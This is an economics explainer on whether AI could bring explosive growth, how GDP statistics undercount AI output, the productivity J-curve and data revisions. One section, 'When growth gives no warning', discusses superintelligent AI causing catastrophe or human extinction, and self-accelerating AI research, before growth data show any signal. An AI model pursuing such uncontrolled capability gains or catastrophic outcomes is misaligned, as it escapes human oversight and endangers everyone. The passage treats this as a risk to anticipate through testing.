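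Jones and Davidson also disagreed about how much income per person would rise if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks. Jones calculated a 50 percent increase, and Davidson a fourfold increase. If workers stay at their current tasks, the formula gives Davidson's answer at his elasticity of two-thirds and Jones's at about 0.37. If workers could move between tasks, output would at least double at any elasticity, so Jones's figure requires both poor substitution and workers who don't change tasks.

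By the end, Davidson and Jones disagreed less. Davidson agreed that bottlenecks would eventually slow growth if AI could only provide services. Jones found a decade of 30 percent growth more plausible than permanent growth at that rate, which would make people about 250 billion times richer after a century.

### Regulation, energy and land

Jones also expects resistance from people who stand to lose. Doctors and lawyers would fight their replacement, and governments would hesitate to dismiss unionized staff. Davidson answered that a single region that allowed full automation would outgrow the rest, which would then copy it or shrink in importance.

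Erdil and Besiroglu side with Davidson and conclude that regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, which spread despite arms control because the incentive to have them was so strong. Britain tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to keep its industrial machinery and skilled workers from leaving the country, but smugglers defeated the ban.

However, regulation would only have to slow AI down. If output took 80 years to increase ten-thousandfold, it would grow by about 12 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is the longest that full automation could plausibly take once AI starts to affect growth. They add that automating the last tasks brings the largest gains, so growth would be concentrated near the end.

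As for physical limits, they estimate that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about 1,000 times the energy people use, and that cities and other built-up land cover only 1.5 percent of habitable land. Even if resource use rose in step with output, output could grow about a hundredfold, which would take roughly 17 years at 30 percent a year.

Those are upper limits, and we can infer little from them about how fast anyone could build the power plants. The best precedent for rapid construction is China's catch-up growth, which reached 15 percent in individual years. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help double that rate, which is possible, but no country has done it.

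They also ask how much growth would slow if some inputs, such as land, were fixed. Doubling the machines and AI workers would then less than double output. They estimate that growth could still accelerate if a 1 percent increase in machines and AI workers raised output by at least 0.68 percent, because new ideas would make up the other 0.32. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that the 0.32 depends on the return to research, which would probably shrink as AI researchers multiplied. It expects AI to raise growth, perhaps dramatically, but doubts that 30 percent growth could ever last.

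Erdil and Besiroglu think each obstacle is unlikely to block explosive growth on its own, but they give only about even odds that such growth happens this century if AI can do nearly all human work. Individually unlikely obstacles can still add up to that much doubt, especially when the models have never been tested on data from an automated economy.

### When growth gives no warning

All of these arguments concern an economy that keeps running. Some people worry that AI could cause a catastrophe while growth is still ordinary, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction. O'Neill and colleagues include human extinction as one of five paths in their chart of possible futures for world GDP per person.

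This could happen because the bottlenecks that slow the economy don't necessarily slow AI research. An AI company doesn't have to rewire buildings or persuade hospitals to change their procedures before it trains a better system. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as its own set of tasks that substitute poorly for one another. In 49 percent of its simulations, progress keeps accelerating with no additional computing power and no additional researchers. The range of outcomes is wide, and the model ignores some limits, such as the computing power that experiments need. Such an acceleration would not need an investment boom, so it might barely show up in GDP until firms began to use the results.

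Weak links would also make damage to a group of tasks reduce output more than automating those tasks would raise it. Suppose the tasks account for 10 percent of spending and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Making them free raises total output by 11 percent, but destroying nine-tenths of their output cuts total output by almost half. Charles Jones argues more generally that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its dangers sooner, for example if someone used AI to attack the financial system or misuse a virology lab.

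The usual reply, that an AI capable of causing a catastrophe would first be valuable enough to speed up growth, depends on how quickly firms adopt what the laboratories build. If AI becomes dangerous within a year or two and businesses need ten years to reorganize around it, Christiano's four-year doubling of world output might never happen, and GDP growth could still be 2 or 3 percent in the last quarter before the disaster. No growth threshold would help in that case, so a warning would have to come from tests of AI systems and measures of how fast AI research is moving.

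## How much of AI's output do GDP statistics miss?

Ordinary growth figures would also mislead if AI were already adding output that statisticians don't record. This may be happening, because more than 100 million Americans use AI chatbots, most without paying, and GDP values things at the price people pay. But an error that stays the same size from year to year hardly affects the growth rate. The unrecorded output would have to be growing quickly compared with the whole economy to hide a break from trend.

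The US national accounts have no line for AI (Highfill and Samuels 2026, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*). According to Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, the tables behind GDP distinguish three types of circular saw blade but group AI software with all other software. New government surveys to separate the two would take many years. For now, analysts have to work out case by case where the accounts record AI's output.

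### Five ways AI enters GDP

| Form of AI | What GDP includes | What it leaves out | Is output or price at issue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid consumer subscription | The fee, as consumption | Value to the user above the fee | Price |
| Free chatbot | Only the advertising or paid products it helps to sell | Value to the user | Output |
| AI that a firm buys as an input | Nothing beyond the value of what the firm sells | Better products, if price indexes miss them | Price of the firm's own product |
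| Software a firm writes for itself | The cost of making it, as investment | Value above cost | Both |
| Data center with imported chips | Investment minus imports | Very little | Price, but mainly for TFP |

By design, GDP does not directly count the output of free chatbots. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter of the new international accounting standard, values a company's output at its price, which here is zero. It argues that free products still enter GDP indirectly, because the company recovers their cost through a premium version or advertising. But when investors cover the cost instead, nobody makes a final purchase, and even the electricity used to produce the answers drops out of GDP.

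AI that a firm buys is an intermediate input, like the flour in a loaf of bread. Highfill and colleagues give the example of a software designer who pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the finished program for $100. GDP rises by $100, of which the accounts credit $25 to the AI company and $75 to the designer. It would also have risen by $100 if the designer had written the program unaided. The benefit of AI appears when the designer finishes two programs in the time that one used to take. Statisticians can record this without knowing anything about AI, provided they measure the price of programs correctly. (If the license runs for more than a year, it generally counts as an investment.)

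Software that a firm writes for itself has no market price, so statisticians value it at what it cost to make. In another of Highfill and colleagues' examples, a telecommunications company spends $50 on research and $50 on programming to build its own AI customer service system, and GDP rises by $100. If AI coding tools let the company build the same system for $50, recorded investment would fall by half, and real investment would stay the same only if the price index also fell by half. Without that correction, a large gain in programming productivity would look like a drop in investment.

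Missed quality improvements in imported chips distort TFP more than GDP. Suppose a $100 million data center contains $70 million of imported chips and servers. GDP subtracts imports, so it rises by only the remaining $30 million. If the price index misses an improvement in the chips, statisticians understate real investment and real imports by about the same amount, and the two errors cancel in GDP. But the economy then has more computing capital than the figures show, and the output from this extra capital is counted as TFP growth.

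### What a better model does to real GDP

Suppose a chatbot subscription costs $20 a month both this year and last, and total spending is unchanged, but the new model is twice as useful. If statisticians treat the two models as the same product, they record no change in price or real output. If they judge that $20 now buys twice as much, they record a 50 percent fall in the price index, which doubles measured real output.

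The effect on GDP growth depends on how much final buyers spend on AI:

understated growth ≈ AI's share of final spending × ln(recorded price ÷ true price)

The logarithm matters because a 50 percent price fall doubles what a dollar buys, while a 90 percent fall multiplies it by ten. If AI accounts for 0.5 percent of final spending and the price index misses a 50 percent price fall, statisticians understate that year's growth by 0.5 × ln 2, or 0.35 percentage points. The next table gives the understatement for other cases, in percentage points.

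| AI's share of final spending | Missed price fall of 20 percent | Missed price fall of 50 percent | Missed price fall of 94 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 percent | 0.1 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| 2 percent | 0.4 | 1.4 | 5.6 |

The last column, though extreme, is based on real price data. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey 2026) tracked the cheapest available model at each level of benchmark performance. The price per token, the small unit of text by which companies charge for AI, fell by about 97 percent a year. Answers also got about 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of an answer fell by about 94 percent, and a dollar bought roughly 16 times as many answers as a year earlier.

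Official price indexes aren't built to track AI prices. Korinek and McKelvey note that quality-adjusted price declines of 20 to 30 percent a year already count as outliers. To measure packaged software prices, the Bureau of Economic Analysis adjusts a general producer price index for software publishers. Highfill and colleagues expect the bureau would need private data to estimate AI prices until government agencies collect their own. New products also tend to enter the indexes late. Video recorders and cell phones joined the US consumer price index about a decade after they appeared, when their prices had already fallen by around 80 percent.

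Korinek and McKelvey calculate that US GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all of the improvement in AI had reached final buyers. They call this an upper bound, and it depends heavily on the averaging method. By their figures, AI services earned about 0.1 percent of GDP in 2023 and 0.23 percent in 2024, while their quality-adjusted output grew 39-fold. Weighting that growth by the 2023 share adds 3.8 points to GDP growth, and weighting it by the 2024 share adds about 0.2. The official formula takes a geometric average of the two calculations, which gives about 2 points. Updating the weights every quarter to reflect falling prices gives about 0.7 points for 2024 and 1.5 for 2025 from the same data.

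Even these lower numbers depend on the assumptions that firms pass on to their customers every improvement in the AI they buy, and that models with the same benchmark score are worth the same to users. Consumers spend far less on AI services than firms do. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer AI revenue in 2025, which would be less than 0.05 percent of US GDP even if Americans had paid all of it. At that share, GDP statistics that missed the entire 94 percent price fall would understate growth by little more than 0.1 percentage points.

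### What people would accept to give up AI

A price index can't measure the value of a product that has always been free, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate its consumer surplus, the value people get from it beyond what they pay. They call the wider project GDP-B (the B stands for "benefits"). The method dates from *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (2018), in which Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis asked people how much money they would accept to lose access to various digital services.

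For generative AI, the researchers surveyed about 1,500 US adults in July 2025 and 1,900 in March 2026. Each respondent saw one randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500 and said whether they would accept it to give up all AI tools for a month. The researchers drew a demand curve from the share who refused each amount, and the area under the curve gives the average monthly value per user. They multiplied this by the number of users and by twelve.

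| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average compensation for one month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median compensation | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the newest estimate of the consumer surplus from generative AI, $183 billion for July 2026. An earlier calculation by Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), put the 2024 surplus at $97 billion, compared with about $7 billion of US revenue for the leading AI companies.

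The gap between the average and the median shows that a minority of users account for most of the value. Half of users would give up AI for a month for about $11, while 12 percent refused even $500. The calculation leaves out any value above $500, so its result may be too low. On the other hand, the question was hypothetical, which gave respondents less reason to answer carefully than in the project's earlier experiments, where some participants really could lose the service. Almost half of the respondents also used AI for work, and GDP may already include some of the value they get from that use.

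Taken at face value, the surplus grew by $67 billion between July 2025 and July 2026. Counting all of that increase as output would have raised US growth that year by about 0.2 percentage points. This is more than CBO expects AI to add to TFP growth, but small compared with the swings in growth since 1948.

The surveys also cast doubt on the very high growth rates derived from benchmarks. Korinek and McKelvey's measure of AI output grew more than twentyfold in 2025. Consumer surplus rose by 58 percent in the year to July 2026, partly because there were more users. The average value per user fell slightly between March and July, even as models kept improving. Surplus and real output are different concepts and needn't grow at the same rate, but a subscriber who mostly wants help with emails gains little when a model gets much better at mathematics.

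### Why mismeasurement didn't explain the slowdown after 2004

Economists had a similar argument about the internet. US productivity growth slowed after 2004, just as smartphones and social networks spread, and some suspected that the statistics had missed continued growth. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calculated how much output would have to be missing. If productivity had kept growing at the earlier pace, GDP in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion (15 percent) higher, or $8,400 per person.

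He then looked for the missing output in four ways:

- **Other countries:** Productivity growth slowed in 29 of 30 countries. If unmeasured digital goods were the cause, the slowdown should have been larger where people used or produced more information technology, but there was no such pattern.
- **Consumer surplus:** Most published estimates of the internet's value to consumers came to $132 billion a year or less. The largest, which counted 10.8 hours of leisure a day at the average wage, implied a gain of $842 billion since 2004, less than a third of what was needed.
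- **Digital industries:** To supply the missing $2.7 trillion, the industries that make computers, software and online services would have had to grow by about 440 percent between 2004 and 2015. They grew by 64 percent in the official data. Equivalently, their prices would have had to fall by 65 percent instead of 15.
- **Incomes:** If firms were paying workers to make things that they then gave away, total income should have exceeded total recorded output. It did, but the gap opened in 1998, during the productivity boom, and the extra income went mainly to profits.

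Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, tried to correct the statistics directly. They found many errors, but correcting them made the slowdown in labor productivity slightly worse. Official prices for computers and communications equipment were somewhat less accurate after 2004 than before. But the United States made far more of this equipment in the 1990s, so the earlier errors understated domestic output by more.

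Byrne and colleagues also object to counting free services as missing GDP. Someone who enjoys a social network is using their own time to produce something for themselves, much as when they watch television or play soccer with their children. This makes people better off, but it doesn't mean businesses produce more per hour. Syverson notes that GDP has never measured consumer surplus. Cars and antibiotics gave people far more value than they cost, and the growth figures of the time didn't include the difference. A fair comparison of the AI era with earlier ones has to either estimate consumer surplus for every era or leave it out entirely.

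### Does the same reasoning apply to AI?

To apply Syverson's arithmetic to AI, suppose that true US growth had been one percentage point a year higher than recorded since the start of 2023. By mid-2026, the missing output would have been about 3.5 percent of GDP, or $1.1 trillion a year. So far, the GDP-B estimate of $183 billion covers a sixth of that, a smaller share than the most generous estimate for the internet covered in Syverson's calculation.

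Korinek and McKelvey accept that mismeasurement of AI is probably too small today to move the headline figures much, but they expect this to change. Better chips and free websites were useful only as far as people had time to use them, which limited how much value could go unrecorded. AI might do the work itself, which would remove that limit.

This is a good reason to expect AI to have a larger effect on the economy, but less reason to expect a larger error in GDP statistics. When an insurer uses AI to process the same number of claims with half the staff, its hours worked fall and its output per hour rises. Statisticians can measure that change without a price for AI. AI's effect should be more visible when it replaces workers in a business whose output statisticians already measure well.

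Errors are more likely where output is hard to measure. Government services and software written in-house are the clearest cases, because statisticians value both by what they cost. Health care and education have prices, but it is hard to tell how much of a price increase pays for better treatment or teaching.

Work can also move out of the market. If a family has a free chatbot draft a will instead of paying a lawyer $500, GDP falls by $500, even though the family still gets a will and keeps the money. If enough people did this, AI would appear to slow growth. In *Measuring AI's economic impact* (2025), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle suggests tracking how people use their time at home and at work. Such data could reveal this shift, but few suitable statistics exist.

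### What the new accounting standard changes

National statisticians follow a common rulebook, the United Nations' System of National Accounts. The 2025 edition replaces one from 2008, and countries are supposed to adopt it in 2029–30. Its largest change in this area is to treat data as an asset. If a firm builds a customer database for its own use and expects to use the data for more than a year, the new rules count the spending as investment, which adds to GDP, rather than as an expense, as the old rules did.

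Santiago Calderón (2026), in *Toward Economics Statistics On*, estimates how counting data as investment would change US GDP. He works out what share of their time workers in different occupations spend producing lasting data (90 percent for data entry workers and 40 percent for data scientists, for example), takes that share of their pay and adds other costs. The total was $875 billion in 2024. Including this investment raises average GDP growth in 2002–24 from 2.14 to 2.21 percent a year. The difference is only 0.07 points because firms were already producing a lot of data at the start of the period.

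Valuing data at cost raises the same problem as valuing in-house software at cost. If AI makes it cheaper to build a database, recorded investment falls unless the price index falls along with the cost. Santiago Calderón's index adjusts for productivity using a five-year average of TFP growth in two computing industries, so a sudden jump in productivity would take five years to enter the index fully. Those TFP figures also depend on the official software prices, so any error in those prices carries over into the index.

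For AI itself, the new standard mostly changes labeling. It classes AI systems as a special type of software and encourages, but does not require, countries to report them separately. Separate reporting would show how much firms invest in AI, but AI rented by the month would still count as an intermediate input. Free services stay outside GDP, although the draft chapter describes a supplementary account that would include them.

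The US figures won't include any of this before the end of the decade. When statisticians add it, they will also revise past growth, and any threshold based on the old growth figures will need the same revision.

### How large a break could stay hidden?

The estimate below uses deliberately generous assumptions. Its first line comes from the GDP-B surveys. The other two assume fast progress in areas where statisticians would miss all of it.

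| Where output could go missing | Assumption | Points of GDP growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbots | Surplus keeps growing by $67 billion a year | 0.2 |
| Software | 2 percent of GDP; a dollar buys 15 percent more each year | 0.3 |
| Government and nonprofit services | About 15 percent of GDP; 2 percent more output a year for the same cost | 0.3 |

The total is 0.8 points a year. Unrecorded improvements in health care and education might bring it to about one point. That is enough to hide a historical speed-up such as Syverson's example of 0.7 points, but it is well below Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound, which requires almost every improvement in AI to reach final buyers.

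Even one point probably overstates the hidden change in trend, because statisticians missed improvements in the past too. In the 1990s, a government commission put the unrecorded gains from new and better goods at 0.5 percentage points a year or more. If AI merely replaces smartphones and the internet as the main source of such gains, the error stays about the same size and the trend in the official figures is roughly right.

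Nonfarm business productivity figures could understate growth by much less, because they don't cover government, nonprofits or what people do with free services at home. Of the three lines in the table, only the one for software still applies. It is equivalent to roughly 0.4 points of business productivity growth, since the business sector is about three-quarters of GDP. If recorded growth were 2.2 percent, the true rate could therefore be about 2.6 percent, but it could hardly be 4 percent.

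GDP statistics could not miss explosive growth at AI's present size. If AI made up 2 percent of final spending and GDP grew by 20 percent while the statistics showed 3 percent, the price index would have to miss a 2,000-fold improvement in AI every year. At 5 percent of final spending, it would have to miss only a 20-fold improvement, which is not far from what Korinek and McKelvey measure. The possible error therefore grows quickly as AI's share of spending rises. But in the models of explosive growth, the extra output goes into building more machines, factories and power plants, which statisticians could count even if they could not measure the value of a chatbot.

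## Why might measured productivity lag behind the technology and then overshoot?

A firm that adopts AI usually has to train its staff and redesign its work before it gets much out of the technology. The national accounts count what this preparation costs but mostly leave out what it creates. Measured productivity can therefore fall below its true level while firms prepare and rise above it once the preparation pays off, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) modelled this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* and applied the model to US data on computers. If they are right, AI could already be raising productivity without the figures showing it, and a later jump in the figures could overstate AI's effect.

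### How the error changes sign

Suppose an insurer pays a team $1 million to redesign its claims department around AI. The redesigned department may be as valuable as a $1 million office building, but statisticians would record only the building as investment. The redesign is intangible capital, a lasting business asset without physical form, and the national accounts leave out most such assets. Statisticians count the team's hours as an input but record no output for them, so measured productivity falls.

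Statisticians make the opposite error later, when the department starts to handle more claims with the same staff and computers. They attribute all the extra output to TFP because the inputs they measure haven't changed, but some of it is the return on intangible capital, which has grown.

The net error in any year is the difference between the two:

understated TFP growth = (investment share × growth of intangible investment) − (capital share × growth of intangible capital)

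The investment share is uncounted intangible investment as a share of output, and the capital share is the share of income that uncounted intangible capital earns. When a technology is new, firms have little of this capital but their investment in it is growing fast, so the first term is larger and measured TFP growth is too low. Once investment levels off, the first term drops to zero while the capital is still growing, so measured TFP growth is too high. When the capital stops growing too, measured TFP growth is right again, however much uncounted capital there is.

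### A ten-year example

In a hypothetical economy, true TFP grows by 1 percent a year. Firms start to reorganize around a new technology, and their uncounted investment in intangible capital climbs to 2 percent of GDP, stays there for three years and then falls back to zero. This capital earns 10 percent a year. For simplicity, it never wears out, and the calculation ignores GDP growth.

| Year | Uncounted investment (percent of GDP) | Uncounted capital at start of year (percent of GDP) | Error in TFP growth (points) | Measured TFP growth (percent) |
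|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.45 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | −0.35 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 5.0 | +0.20 | 1.20 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 7.0 | +0.20 | 1.20 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 9.0 | +0.70 | 1.70 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 10.5 | +0.65 | 1.65 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 11.5 | +0.60 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 0 | 12.0 | +0.55 | 1.55 |

In the table, a share multiplied by its growth rate equals the change as a percentage of GDP. In year 3, investment rises by 0.5 percent of GDP. The capital stock is larger than in year 2 by 1 percent of GDP and earns 10 percent, which offsets 0.1 points of that, so measured growth is 0.4 points too low. In year 7, investment falls by 0.5 percent of GDP while earnings on the capital rise by 0.2 percent of GDP, so measured growth is 0.7 points too high.

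Labor productivity is a safer measure than TFP on this count. Its formula doesn't subtract capital of any kind, so only changes in uncounted investment distort it. In the example, measured labor productivity growth is 0.5 points too low for four years, correct for two and 0.5 points too high for the last four. By year 10 the level of labor productivity is right again, but the level of TFP is 1.2 percent too high because statisticians still credit the return on intangible capital to better technology.

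### Estimating invisible assets from share prices

Nobody records what a redesigned claims department is worth, so economists estimate it from the stock market. Investors should be willing to pay for anything that will earn a firm money, whether or not it appears in the accounts. In a competitive market, a firm's market value should therefore be close to the cost of replacing all its assets.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang found in 2002 that each dollar of a firm's computer capital was associated with about $10 of market value. They took this as evidence that firms had built large intangible assets, such as new processes and trained staff, around their computers. That would imply about $9 of these assets for each dollar of computers. Economists can multiply the recorded investment in a technology by such a ratio to estimate the uncounted investment, then add up the estimates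 into a capital stock and put it into the formula.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than in the official figures when intangibles related to computer hardware and software are included. Software accounts for most of the error. Research spending, the third type of investment they studied, causes little error because it had grown steadily for a long time.

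Measured productivity can understate growth for decades. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson 2022), a set of slides on the same research, shows that errors from hardware built up for almost 50 years before the effect reversed, and that measured growth has recently been overstated. Spread over 50 years, an error of 15.9 percent comes to 0.3 percentage points a year. That is three times what CBO expects AI to add to TFP growth, but less than half of the 0.7-point speed-up in labor productivity that Syverson uses as his example.

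An error of this size also cannot fully explain the slowdown after 2004. Even if the whole error had built up between 2004 and 2017, it would have lowered measured growth by about 1.1 percentage points a year, less than the 1.3-point fall in TFP's contribution to growth. Some of the error must have built up earlier, so its effect on growth after 2004 was smaller still.

The stock-market method has obvious weaknesses. A high share price can reflect monopoly power or investors' optimism, and firms with many computers may be worth more because they are better run. If share prices halved, the method would imply that a lot of intangible capital had vanished, although nobody had forgotten their training. The ratio of nine to one probably doesn't carry over to data centers either. If every dollar spent on them came with $9 of reorganization, data center spending of 1 percent of GDP would imply uncounted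 investment of 9 percent of GDP, or about six hours of every worker's 40-hour week. (This assumes that the investment consists of staff time and that labor earns 60 percent of income.)

Other research supports the general claim that firms make a lot of uncounted investment. McGrattan (2017), in *Intangible Capital and Measured Productivity*, notes that firms invest about as much in intangible assets such as research, software and brands as in physical ones, and that GDP includes only part of the intangible investment. She adds that hours and investment can therefore change a lot while measured TFP barely moves.

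### What happened in factories that adopted AI

The best evidence of a J-curve for AI itself comes from American manufacturing. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used two Census Bureau surveys, covering 2017 and 2021, and financial data on tens of thousands of businesses. They measured how intensively each plant used AI and compared plants similar in size, industry, management, equipment and other technology.

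Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. In the 2021 data, a plant with AI use one standard deviation above average had 1.33 percent lower TFP. Comparing firms with their own past between 2012 and 2017 shows a loss of around 2 percent for the same difference in AI use. McElheran and colleagues also estimated a loss of 44 percent for plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had the expertise, but that estimate applies to about 3 percent of the sample, and they don't think it is representative.

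Firms that used AI in 2017 and survived to 2021 grew faster than others in sales, employment and labor productivity over those four years. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with roughly 2 percent higher labor productivity growth over the same period. This is about as large as the typical initial loss, so it isn't clear that the average adopter had a net gain by 2021. The comparison also leaves out firms that closed, which makes the recovery look better than it was. McElheran and colleagues could not determine when the gains exceeded the losses.

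McElheran and colleagues attribute these losses more to adjustment costs than to the mismeasurement in the formula. Adopters held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Plants at least 25 years old lost the most, and roughly half of their loss came from giving up management practices that had worked, such as making sure that ordinary workers knew the production targets. Accounts that included intangible capital would record this as a loss, so correcting the official figures would make these plants look worse. If AI adoption mostly follows this pattern, the measured dip in productivity is real.

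It is unclear how much of this applies to chatbots and AI agents. The 2021 survey came before generative AI, and factory AI then meant things like cameras that check products for defects. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) finds that only 22.8 percent of plants reported any AI use in 2021. An office worker can start using a chatbot without stopping a production line, so the initial losses may be smaller, but the gains may also be smaller until the firm reorganizes around the technology.

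### Where is AI on the curve?

Brynjolfsson thinks the payoff from AI has begun. His coauthor Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group in August 2026, thinks it is too early to say very precisely where AI is on the curve. He compared each sector's contribution to US productivity growth in 2019–25 with its contribution in 2007–19, and found that contributions had risen more in sectors where more firms had adopted AI, though the relationship was weak enough to be chance. The relationship is more than twice as strong without retail, whose contribution rose a lot despite little AI use, but Syverson acknowledges that dropping an inconvenient sector is risky.

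Others have placed AI on the curve with more confidence and less evidence. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts AI-assisted software development at the bottom, arguing that firms have adopted the tools but not yet the habits of specifying and checking the work. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) says the return on AI is "there, but delayed". Neither paper measures the uncounted investment. The index assumes that the benefits arrive over 24 to 42 months, yet it also says that the delay for a major technology can last 20 to 30 years. If the delay can be that long, a weak productivity figure in any one year could never count as evidence against AI.

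### What would count against the J-curve?

Syverson is right that slow measured growth, even with wide adoption, doesn't prove that AI is having no effect, but anyone who claims there is a hidden effect should have other evidence for it.

The most direct evidence would be the time people spend on reorganization. Uncounted investment would have to rise by 5 percent of GDP, or about $1.6 trillion a year, to hide one percentage point of labor productivity growth a year for five years. If this were all staff time, the average worker would spend over three hours more of each 40-hour week on training and redesign than before. Surveys of firms and workers ought to detect that, but they could easily miss the extra 40 minutes a week needed to hide 0.2 points a year for five years. Hiding ten points a year would take nearly seven extra hours a week in the first year and as much again in the second,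 so the J-curve is no reason to think explosive growth could go unnoticed.

Another check is whether early adopters become more productive than other firms. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003) found that firms' productivity gains from computers were small in the first year and peaked after about seven. If firms that reorganized around generative AI in 2023 and 2024 are no more productive by 2031 than similar firms that waited, it will be hard to keep blaming the delay on unfinished preparation.

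The spending also has to create something that lasts. If the insurer abandons its new claims system after a year, the $1 million was an ordinary loss and the low productivity figure was correct. Studies that count the money and hours firms put into AI projects without following what happens to the projects will therefore overstate the hidden investment.

### Why a later surge can mislead

People mostly cite the J-curve to explain weak productivity figures, but it is equally a reason to doubt strong ones. In the ten-year example, measured TFP growth rises from 0.5 percent in year 1 to 1.7 percent in year 7. That 1.2-percentage-point increase would look like the arrival of another general-purpose technology, even though true TFP growth never changed.

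The extra output in such a surge is real and makes people better off. But part of it is the return on work that firms paid for years before, and part comes from staff going back from redesigning the business to serving customers. Neither can raise growth indefinitely. An observer who took 1.7 percent as the new trend would see growth fall below it once the intangible capital stopped growing.

The overstatement could matter for the records that AI would have to beat. If measured TFP growth reached 2.5 percent a year, it would be faster than in the best postwar era. With an overstatement of 0.7 points, the true rate would be 1.8 percent, which the United States has matched before. (The old records contain errors of the same kind, so the comparison is less unfair than it sounds, but nobody knows whether the errors are equally large.)

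Averaging over a long period removes much of the problem. Over all ten years of the example, measured TFP growth averages 1.12 percent, close to the true 1 percent, and average labor productivity growth is exactly right. This works only if the period covers both the dip and the overshoot. If growth is understated for as long with AI as it was with computer hardware, even a ten-year average would be too low.

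## How soon are the figures published, and how much are they revised?

Waiting reduces ordinary errors in the statistics, though it doesn't add the intangible capital they leave out. US agencies publish a first estimate of GDP four weeks after a quarter ends, then revise it for years as better data arrive. For 2000–15, the first estimate of a quarter's labor productivity growth differed from the revised figure five years later by an average of 1.6 percentage points. Early data can therefore easily mislead about a small change in trend.

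### The US timetable

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) measures output, and about a week later the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) divides it by hours worked. Most of the dates below come from BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) and BLS's *Productivity News Releases*. The industry figures for 2025 appeared in BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release*.

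| Figure | Time after the period ends | Latest example |
|---|---|---|
| First GDP estimate | 4 weeks | Third quarter of 2026, on October 29 |
| First productivity estimate | 5 weeks | Third quarter of 2026, on November 5 |
| Second GDP estimate | 8 weeks | Third quarter of 2026, on November 25 |
| Second productivity estimate | 9 to 10 weeks | Third quarter of 2026, due in December |
| Third GDP estimate | 12 weeks | Third quarter of 2026, due December 23 |
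| Third productivity estimate | 18 weeks | Third quarter of 2026, due in February 2027 |
| TFP for the business sector | 11 weeks | 2025, on March 19, 2026 |
| TFP by major industry | Almost 11 months | 2025, on November 20, 2026 |
| TFP for detailed manufacturing industries | 2.5 years | 2023, on June 24, 2026 |

Larger revisions follow once a year. Each February, BLS corrects its survey-based job figures with a nearly complete count of employment, a step called the payroll benchmark, and the new hours normally enter the productivity figures in March. Each September, BEA revises about five years of GDP data in its annual update, and the changes enter the productivity figures in November. Every five years, BEA also does a comprehensive revision, which can change GDP figures for all past years and even the definition of output.

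The TFP figure published in March is preliminary. For the latest year, BLS sorts capital into only six types, compared with 90 for earlier years, according to BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). The single category for equipment combines servers with trucks and machine tools. A server loses value quickly, so it has to earn more per dollar each year to be worth buying. If firms shift their spending toward servers during an AI boom, capital input probably grows faster than the six-type figure shows, and BLS counts the difference as TFP growth until it has the detailed data.

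### Why the figures change

The agencies measure output and hours from different sources, so an error in either causes an error in productivity. For the fourth quarter of 2025, BLS first reported that output grew by 2.6 percent and hours fell by 0.2 percent, which made productivity growth 2.8 percent. Less than three weeks later, BLS revised productivity growth to 1.8 percent, according to *US Labor Productivity Growth Slows to 1.8% in Q4 2025* (Ferreira, 2026). Output growth had been revised to 1.5 percent, but the change in hours had not been revised. Five days before the revision, BLS had published annual TFP using the old output figure.

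*How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?* (Glaser, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), the main study of long-run revisions, finds that estimates of hours settle within about two years but estimates of output take about five. BEA bases its early figures partly on projections and rough indicators, such as how cold the weather was, and replaces these as survey and tax data come in. Later revisions often come from changes to BEA's methods and its definition of output, so a figure published five years later reflects both better measurement and a slightly different definition of what is being measured.

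Productivity growth is usually revised more than GDP growth. The productivity figures leave out government and most nonprofits, whose output BEA rarely revises by much, so any revision to GDP falls on the remaining three-quarters of the economy. For example, between October and November, BEA raised its estimate of GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026 from 3.4 to 4.3 percent. If the whole revision is in nonfarm business, output growth there rises by about 1.2 percentage points (0.9 ÷ 0.76). The first productivity estimate of 3.6 percent doesn't include this revision, so the December update could raise it by a point or more unless the figures for hours change too.

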